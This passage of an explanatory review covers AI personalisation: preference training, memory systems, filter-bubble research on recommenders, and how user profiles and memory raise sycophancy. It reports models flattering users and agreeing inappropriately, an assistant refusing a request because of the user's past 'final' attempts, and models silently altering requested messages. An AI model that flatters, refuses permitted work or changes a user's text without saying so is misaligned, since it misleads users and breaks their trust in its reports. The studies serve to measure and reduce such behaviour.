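Instead of describing a person in words, developers can train a model on the answers people prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to chatbot answers in 2023. They used direct preference optimisation, which starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

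loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)) ] )

Here y₁ is the answer the person preferred and y₂ is the other one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model being trained may differ from the original.

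Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes about 1.39, its σ value is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. Over thousands of pairs, the model shifts towards the kinds of answers people chose.

Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's ratings together and another to adapt to each person by placing ten extra vectors before that person's prompt. The model processes these vectors as it does words, but they don't correspond to any actual words. Each person's set is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so the method resembles matrix factorisation, which uses data from many people to help describe each one. New users get a generic set.

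Training can pick up tastes that people would struggle to put into words. But people can't read and correct ten vectors as they could a stored note. Training also reinforces whatever people reward, which in this study included flattery.

### Which route do people prefer?

Two years after the first study, 530 of the participants came back and talked with four versions of a model side by side, without knowing which was which. One version had a personal profile in its prompt. For some people the profile contained only demographic details, while for others it included a summary of their past conversations and ratings.

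| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Untailored | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's ratings in general. After full conversations, people rated the model adapted to them individually only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on everyone's ratings.

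The profile version did worse than the model with no personalisation, but its shorter answers explained much of the gap. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile version's disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, while the personally trained model still did better than the untailored one. The experiment also used fairly small models from Meta's Llama family. A stronger model might make better use of a profile, as the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest, so this experiment is weak evidence against the profiles and memories in today's leading assistants.

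The researchers also asked which methods people found acceptable. Methods that rely on what users deliberately state or rate averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. People saw chat history as useful but scored it lower for autonomy. Yet in the studies above, nearly all of ChatGPT's memories were notes it had made automatically from chat history.

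### Personalising too much

OpenAI says it evaluates whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps its notes current. An assistant also needs to leave out memories that are irrelevant to the question. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call failing to do this over-personalisation, and measured it with 1,700 test questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. They looked for three faults: irrelevant personal details, the same details in answer after answer, and sycophancy. Some questions were bait that resembled the person's interests but was not about them.

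The researchers tested six language models with and without memory. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory, 56 with simple retrieval and 40 with the worst of the more elaborate systems.

Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no personal details to insert and so scored almost 100 on the questions about unrelated topics. But adding memory also made the answers more repetitive, which the memoryless model's lack of personal details doesn't explain. Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to the systems retrieving notes even when none was relevant. The models' attention, a measure of how strongly they draw on each part of the prompt, was then more than twice as high for the notes as for the question, after adjusting for length.

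With GPT-4o mini, a system called MEMOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval, but it over-personalised more. Filtering the notes afterwards reduced this only somewhat and often made useful personalisation worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may over-personalise less.

### When history overrides the current request

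An assistant may also hold users to what they said before, even after they change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of how assistants used past interactions and handled users' changes of direction. In one report, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and it interpreted this as procrastination.

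Yang then tested six models. In each run, a model spent ten rounds discussing a staffing decision with a simulated executive, who then asked for a message that went against the discussion. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. The five models that Yang retested without the earlier discussion wrote the message every time.

Reluctance isn't always a fault, since a good adviser might well ask what had changed after ten rounds of argument for one course. Altering the message without saying so is harder to defend. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, often an apology or a more conciliatory tone. The test also doesn't show how strongly a few stored notes would affect a model, because the history here was part of the same conversation.

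In a further experiment, 360 people used an assistant with scripted replies. All decided to withdraw from an investment and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The experiment varied the assistant's response, not its personalisation, so it shows how easily people miss such a change but not how often assistants make one. The physician's equivalent would be to ask for a letter that moves a patient from A to B and sign one that says the change is under review.

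### Notes about the professional and notes about the client

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory should follow three kinds of preference: instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints, and preferences implied by facts such as living near San Francisco. All three describe the user, but in professional work the most important preferences often belong to someone else, such as the patient for whom a physician is choosing a drug.

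A note about a professional's preferred summary format can safely apply to every client, but a note about strategy may not. A lawyer's AI assistant could store "prefers to settle" after a case in which the client wanted to avoid a trial, then retrieve the note for a client who wants to go to trial. To prevent this, the system would have to keep a record in the note of whose preference it was and which case it came from.

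## Does personalisation narrow what people see?

The filter bubble thesis combines three claims: that algorithms narrow what people see, that they narrow it more than people's own choices would, and that the narrower range changes what people believe. An algorithm might show the physician few papers about drug B, for example. But she might have skipped those papers anyway, and reading them might not have changed what she prescribes.

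To show that an algorithm narrows exposure, researchers have to compare what it selects with what people would otherwise see. To show that it narrows exposure more than people's own habits do, they also need to know what people would have picked for themselves. To show an effect on beliefs, they have to change what people see and then measure their opinions. Most of this research concerns politics, and none of the studies below tested what professionals read for their work.

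### Measuring diversity

A common measure of diversity is Shannon entropy. It is higher when a person's reading covers more topics and covers them more evenly:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a topic's share of the person's reading, the sum runs over all topics, and the unit is the bit. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of topics, which is easier to interpret. Suppose two people read about the same four topics:

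| Reader | Share of each topic | Entropy | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |
| Uneven | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |

Whether personalisation appears to narrow what people see depends on how their reading is categorised. If someone reads about guns, abortion and taxes from a single political viewpoint, their reading is varied when measured by topic but not when measured by viewpoint.

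Researchers can calculate entropy for one person or for a whole group, and the two can differ. If four people each read about a different topic, each person has an effective number of topics of 1, while the group has 4. If all four people read equally about all four topics, both numbers are 4. The filter bubble thesis predicts that each person reads narrowly while the population as a whole reads widely, so a study that measures only the group could miss the narrowing.

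### The algorithm or the viewer?

People see a lot of content they already agree with, but algorithms are only partly responsible. Reviewing earlier work, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that like-minded sources supply a significant share of what people see on Facebook, and that algorithmic personalisation explains some but not most of this. People who find news without an algorithm may also see a narrow range of it. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026) note in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles* that search and social media generally expose people to a broader range of news than going straight to a news site does.

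Several research teams have used automated accounts (bots) to follow YouTube's recommendations, and some found that the recommendations were politically biased. These audits cannot show that the algorithm makes viewing more partisan, because a real user might have chosen even more partisan videos without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added the missing comparison between what people watched and what they would have seen by following recommendations. They used the viewing histories of real Americans from 2021 and 2022. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos as a real person, which gave YouTube the same data about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one picked the top video in the sidebar,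 one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content, and a further experiment found a similar pattern for far-left viewers. The difference was small for people with centrist histories.

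The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. After a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few after 90 videos.

These results suggest that YouTube's algorithm was not causing heavy partisan viewing. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' own preferences, because people's real viewing includes recommendations they clicked, and older recommendations may have helped form their tastes. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of "borderline" content, so the study cannot show whether complaints about the earlier algorithm were justified.

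Algorithms may have more influence when people have no settled tastes. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a subject they knew nothing about. When an algorithm controlled what they saw, they tended to explore only a limited part of the available information. Newcomers to a subject may not know what is missing, unlike partisan viewers, who usually know that another side exists.

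### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

To test the effect on beliefs, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. A balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while a slanted version recommended three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

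With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. People's own preferences had a smaller effect. Liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by choosing at random. However, the researchers set the strength of the slant, so these figures don't show whether slant or preference matters more on the real YouTube.

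The slant had little effect on opinions. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most differences between the slanted and balanced versions were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and moved moderates 0.05 to the right if their first video was conservative. The average would shift by 0.05 if a fifth of the participants moved one step to the right on every five-point question.

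The experiments had enough participants to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so the lack of larger effects is informative. Among moderates who saw slanted recommendations, those whose first video was conservative ended up with more conservative opinions than those whose first video was liberal.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become more and more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. The researchers also analysed YouTube's real recommendations and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

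Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that algorithms cause polarisation. That is reasonable for the claim that a few slanted videos radicalise large numbers of viewers, but the experiments provide much less evidence about the effects of years of use. An effect of 0.01 per session would have been too small to detect. Over ten sessions, it would add up to 0.1 if none of it faded, but to almost nothing if most of it did. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Pavlak's *Research Record* (2025) that estimating long-term effects might require assumptions about how quickly persuasion fades.

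The experiments also varied the political slant of the recommendations, not how personalised they were. The slanted version was based on the last video a participant had watched and did not use their YouTube history.

*Putting filter bubble effects to the test* reports a more direct test of personalisation, with the opposite result. The recommender chose news based on each person's political orientation and interest in politics. In experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, recommendations that favoured users' political preferences increased ideological polarisation. The finding that slanted recommendations barely affect opinions may therefore not hold for news matched to the reader.

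### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

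One explanation is that feed algorithms have little political influence. Another is that an algorithm's effects persist after someone switches it off, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

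The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The effects are in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
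| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17* | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had small effects by the usual rule of thumb, but they could matter across a large platform. Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed. People who switched also gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

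The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, one researcher's university, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Switching the algorithm off may have failed to undo its effects because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. After seven weeks, people on the algorithmic feed followed more accounts belonging to conservative activists than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. When Gauthier and colleagues compared what both groups would see in chronological order, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for those who had used the algorithm.

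This could explain Meta's null result. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it, and X's users also showed no significant change in attitudes when it was switched off for them. If so, neither result shows that the algorithm had no influence before it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment did become less polarised. Leaving the platform also removes posts from followed accounts.

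The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the researchers inferred its lasting effect by comparing different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers didn't measure, although the asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics. Finally, X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different algorithms, owners and political content.

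X's effect on opinions also doesn't look much like a filter bubble. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This made Democrats' feeds slightly more politically diverse, with the effective number of sides (liberal and conservative) rising from about 1.2 to 1.4. But the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side, and it showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

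The experiment therefore shows that a feed can shift opinions without confining people to their own side. It cannot show how much of the shift came from personalisation, because the algorithmic feed also adds posts from strangers and favours posts that many other people have liked.

### When a language model ranks the list

Language models could narrow recommendations more than YouTube's current algorithm does. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), using 9,848 short stretches of real YouTube viewing from 97 people. For each stretch, they gave a model summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of 30 videos YouTube recommended next. They asked the model to rank the 30 by how well they fitted the person's history. The main analysis covers right-leaning histories because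 the sample had too few left-leaning ones.

YouTube's own order placed a video that shared the person's political leaning above one that didn't in 50% of cases, the same as a random order. When a language model ranked the videos, this rose to 59–71%, depending on the model. The political leanings in the top ten also became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.51 to about 1.3.

A simpler method, which turned the videos into vectors and ranked them by similarity to the person's history, had much the same effect. It ranked the politically matching video higher 69% of the time. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the goal of matching past viewing, whether or not a language model does the matching.

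Topic and politics are hard to separate in real viewing histories, so the researchers also built artificial ones. After a history of videos from one side of the abortion or immigration debate, the models favoured videos from the other side of that debate over videos on other topics from the same political side. But when every candidate video was on the same topic, the models favoured the side that matched the history.

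Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list. The position-weighted share of such videos in the top five rose from 20% to 35%. There was no significant increase with the third model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An instruction to broaden the range of views and demote extreme content restored political diversity to about YouTube's level but removed most of the improvement in relevance.

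Nobody watched videos from these reranked lists. The study shows what the models would recommend, but not what people would then choose or believe.

### ChatGPT's answers to users with different politics

An assistant can also narrow the range of ideas within an answer. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed with a user's apparent politics. They wrote four statements typical of a Republican voter and four typical of a Democratic voter, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They gave these to ChatGPT through custom instructions or memory, without naming a party. Then they asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no political information.

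The news stories that ChatGPT selected showed no relation to the user's politics, and its descriptions of the effects of climate change were broadly similar. Its answers to more open questions differed. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve America, the answer with Republican instructions included securing the border and setting term limits for Congress, while the answer with Democratic instructions included electoral reform and clean energy. The Republican instructions also affected the answer to a question about improving the world, which included church programmes and enforcing immigration laws.

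Memory and custom instructions influenced ChatGPT's answers in similar ways. Repeating statements of the views up to ten times did not make ChatGPT save them to memory. It saved some only after a longer discussion, and others only after a direct request to remember them.

This was a small study of GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers asked most questions only once in each condition. Some differences could be due to chance, since the news stories changed from day to day even for the same political profile. The consistent pattern across the open questions is harder to explain by chance. The answers without political information most resembled those for the Democratic profile, so removing a user's profile does not guarantee a politically neutral answer.

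A list of problems that matches a user's existing concerns can be accurate and still leave out what the user most needs to consider. This narrowing is separate from sycophancy, because it can happen even if the assistant never says that the user is right.

### Narrow searches without a user profile

A chat interface can narrow a search even when the system has no information about the user. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people to find a live event in New York that they would like to attend. One group used menus and a search box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both. All three groups searched the same catalogue, which had three broad segments: music, sports, and arts and theatre.

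| | Menus and search box | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

The narrowing that Allu and Kagan call an "echo chamber" came from the site's interface. The site had no user profiles and did not try to infer what people were like. People using the menus could see what was available, while people using the chat had to think of something to ask for and then got events that matched their request.

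The value of people's choices differed statistically significantly between chat alone and both tools, but not between chat alone and the menus. But among people who arrived with no particular event in mind, chat users valued their choice about $16 less than menu users did. People looking for something specific did about as well with any interface. Newer AI models did not improve the results.

The physician could have the same problem with an assistant that has no memory. If she asks for the right dose of drug A for a patient with weak kidneys, a direct answer may not mention drug B. Deleting the note about her preference would not help, because her question is already limited to drug A.

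AI search can also broaden what people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in late 2024 with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s website. One group saw ordinary search results, and the other also saw an AI answer above them with links to up to five articles. The AI answers raised the average effective number of topics per reader from 4.58 to 5.55. They also increased readers' consumption of widely read topics by 69%, so readers had more information in common.

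However, the researchers counted every answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. An answer based on several articles can easily cover more topics than one article. When they counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. Like the live-events study, this experiment varied whether AI was present, but did not vary personalisation.

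The two studies are compatible. The *Post* kept its ordinary results below the AI answer, much as the live-events site gave some people both chat and menus. Those people searched almost as widely as people who had only menus. Searches were narrowest when chat replaced the menus.

Who starts the conversation may also matter. In a small experiment, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared a chat that the AI started with one that the user started. The effective number of categories people explored grew by a factor of about 2.4 when the AI started (an entropy gain of 1.24 bits) and about 1.3 when the user did (0.43 bits). Only 14 people used the AI-started version, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But an assistant that began by asking the physician which drugs she had considered could bring up drug B before she asked a question that ruled it out.

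## Do assistants that know their users agree with them too much?

An assistant that brings up drug B can still mislead the physician if it agrees too readily that drug A is the better choice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user, such as telling the physician that her instinct to prescribe A is sound. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, if the physician distrusts new drugs, an assistant could stress the limitations of the trial of B without saying that she is right. The politically tailored answers that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu got from ChatGPT might also count as perspective sycophancy, depending on how much mirroring one considers excessive.

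### When agreement is appropriate

If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, an assistant should suggest vegetarian meals. Because such agreement is appropriate, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification.

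The same stored fact about a user can justify adapting one answer but not another. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can reasonably use technical terms and skip the introduction. If she prefers treatment A but the evidence about her patient supports B, her profession should not affect which treatment the assistant recommends.

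Any measure of sycophancy therefore needs a standard for when the user is wrong. The studies below use exam answers, annotated claims or the verdicts of Reddit users. The Reddit verdicts are the most open to dispute.

### How training rewards agreement

Training a model on the answers people prefer can teach it to agree with users if people favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often they do in three public datasets of people's choices between answers. In two of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the voting site Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries, the figure was about 52%. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable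 answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends a lot on whom developers ask and about what.

Developers also use language models to grade answers during training. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on criteria that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to show this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

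Training of this kind creates a general tendency to agree, and a profile gives the model information about the user's opinions. If the physician asks whether the trial of B is convincing, her question contains no opinion, but a stored note that she prefers A lets the model infer which answer she would like.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues tested whether knowing the user makes models more agreeable. They had 38 students at American colleges use GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, and each student asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They adapted the accounts from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

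The models answered without any context, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history. Another model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
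|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so by these estimates Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to about 75% with a memory profile.

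A profile contains less information than the conversations behind it, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Three models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, when the researchers added unrelated conversations with no information about the user, so part of the effect may come from having any long text in the prompt.

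The study had only 38 students and ten conflicts, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain. Reddit's readers can also judge a conflict unfairly, but the models judged the same ten conflicts in every condition, so unfair verdicts cannot explain why agreement rose when a profile was present. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they had no access to the memory features of commercial assistants, which may work differently.

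The test of perspective sycophancy used conversation histories, but no memory profiles, with two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Each model described possible US policies on topics such as taxes and immigration, with and without a student's history. The student then rated how closely each answer matched their own politics, from 1 to 4. The history alone made no significant difference. Answers matched the student's politics more closely, by a quarter to half a point, when the model could describe those politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all.

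This makes sense because a model can't slant an explanation towards views it hasn't identified. If a student had asked only about statistics homework, the history would reveal little about their views. Agreement sycophancy doesn't require knowing a user's views, since almost anyone who asks "Was I wrong?" would like to hear "no". Consistent with this, how well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it took their side.

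### Does it matter whose profile it is?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the content of a profile matters or only its presence. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. Fourteen models answered each message when given that person's profile, someone else's profile or no profile.

The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from what the matching profile contained rather than from the presence of a profile. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

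These results seem to contradict those from the students' conflicts, where understanding the user better did not increase agreement. The questions may explain the difference, because the students' profiles had little to do with the conflicts, while the researchers wrote each of the 3,298 messages to suit one person. An instruction to personalise could make a model more agreeable in general, and a relevant profile could add information about what would please a particular user.

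Conversation had a smaller effect than a profile. Long chats with a fictional person raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when someone else asked the question. Long technical discussions lowered it slightly. The profile added 2 to 4 points instead of 7 when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation separated it from the question.

When the models had no profile of the user, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. All the users were fictional, so the study measures how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often real users get sycophantic answers.

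### What a note leaves out

Turning a conversation into notes can make sycophancy worse. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with a benchmark called MIST. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality, and the assistant responds. A model later answers a question on the same subject, given either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MEMOS or Zep).

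MIST counts only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no history. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which it switches to the wrong answer that fits the user's misconception:

sycophancy rate = switches to the user's wrong answer ÷ questions answered correctly without history

If a model gets 100 questions right without history and switches to the user's answer on 12 of them, its rate is 12%.

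On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's notes and 41.2% with Mem0's. On science and medicine, it was 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with notes. When a question is moral, a model can more easily take the user's stated principle as the standard they want it to apply, which may explain part of this gap.

Memory systems change both the text a model receives and the wording that introduces it, so the researchers varied each separately. The table shows sycophancy rates on moral questions.

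| Text the model received | Minimal introduction | Memory system's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Both increased sycophancy, but the switch from conversation to notes had the larger effect, probably because the notes kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. If the physician once said that A was safe for weak kidneys and the assistant corrected her, the assistant's notes might contain only her mistake unless she acknowledged the correction.

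The history or notes can also improve answers. In moral cases where the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, they led the model to the correct answer 72–87% of the time.

Extraction explains only part of the effect. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired factual questions with memories that should not count as evidence, such as a user's fondness for a city when the question is which city is the capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer suggested by the user's history 19% of the time when it saw no history, 33% when it saw the full conversation, and 32–43% when it used one of seven memory systems. Most of the increase therefore appeared before anything had been turned into notes. How much harm extraction does may depend on how well the model handles a full conversation.

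### Accurate memories can mislead too

Sycophancy can occur even when an assistant's memories of the user are correct. Ning and colleagues selected test questions whose memories were accurate and relevant. Adding the memories reduced the share of correct answers from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages suggest a small test of about 75 questions, which came from benchmarks designed to expose misuse of memory. The test shows that deleting false memories would not be enough to prevent sycophancy, but it does not establish how often accurate memories mislead.

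OP-Bench, the over-personalisation test described earlier, includes three kinds of sycophancy. A score of 100 means the model fully resisted sycophancy. The ranges cover four memory systems.

| GPT-4o mini's resistance to | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| False statements of fact | 81 | 38–44 |
| One-sided moral claims | 83 | 43–51 |
| Invented memories | 68 | 22–27 |

The last row covers questions about things the user had never told the assistant. Hu and colleagues found that a model with real memories was more likely to go along with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted false facts better, but its score still fell from 89 to between 56 and 62 when it had memory.

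### Do newer models resist?

The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a profile does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. But a model that does well under one test condition may do badly under another. On MIST's moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sycophancy rate of 1.6% when it received the full conversation and 40.2% when it received Mem0's notes.

Ning and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in these studies. With a simple retrieval system, it followed the evidence 99.7% of the time when the evidence contradicted a user's memory. But it answered only 74% of factual questions correctly when a potentially misleading memory was present. The researchers did not report its score without the memory, so some of those errors may have had other causes. Still, models may reject a memory more reliably when the prompt also contains the evidence against it,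 and the physician's assistant would first need to find the trial of B.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Sycophantic advice can change what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

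In one of them, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI adviser for eight rounds. Half had an adviser that endorsed what they had done, and half had one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic adviser felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

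The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. A neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI instead of a human did not weaken it either, even though people trusted the AI less.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, and some described the adviser as "objective" or "honest". In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to consult the sycophantic adviser again. A company that trains its assistant on ratings or return visits could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to. The incentive may be weaker for other tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 study of everyday tasks, cites earlier research in which more agreement did not always increase trust.

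The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from people responding to criticism. They measured intentions shortly after the advice, not what people later did. They also varied sycophancy, not personalisation, so they cannot show whether personal details would strengthen the effects. If profiles make sycophantic answers more common, though, more people will presumably experience these effects.

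### Reducing sycophancy without losing personalisation

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful with memories. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, such an instruction made DeepSeek-V4-Flash 32 points more accurate when evidence contradicted a memory and the model had the full conversation. But it also made the model 13 to 21 points less accurate when it should have used its memories. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

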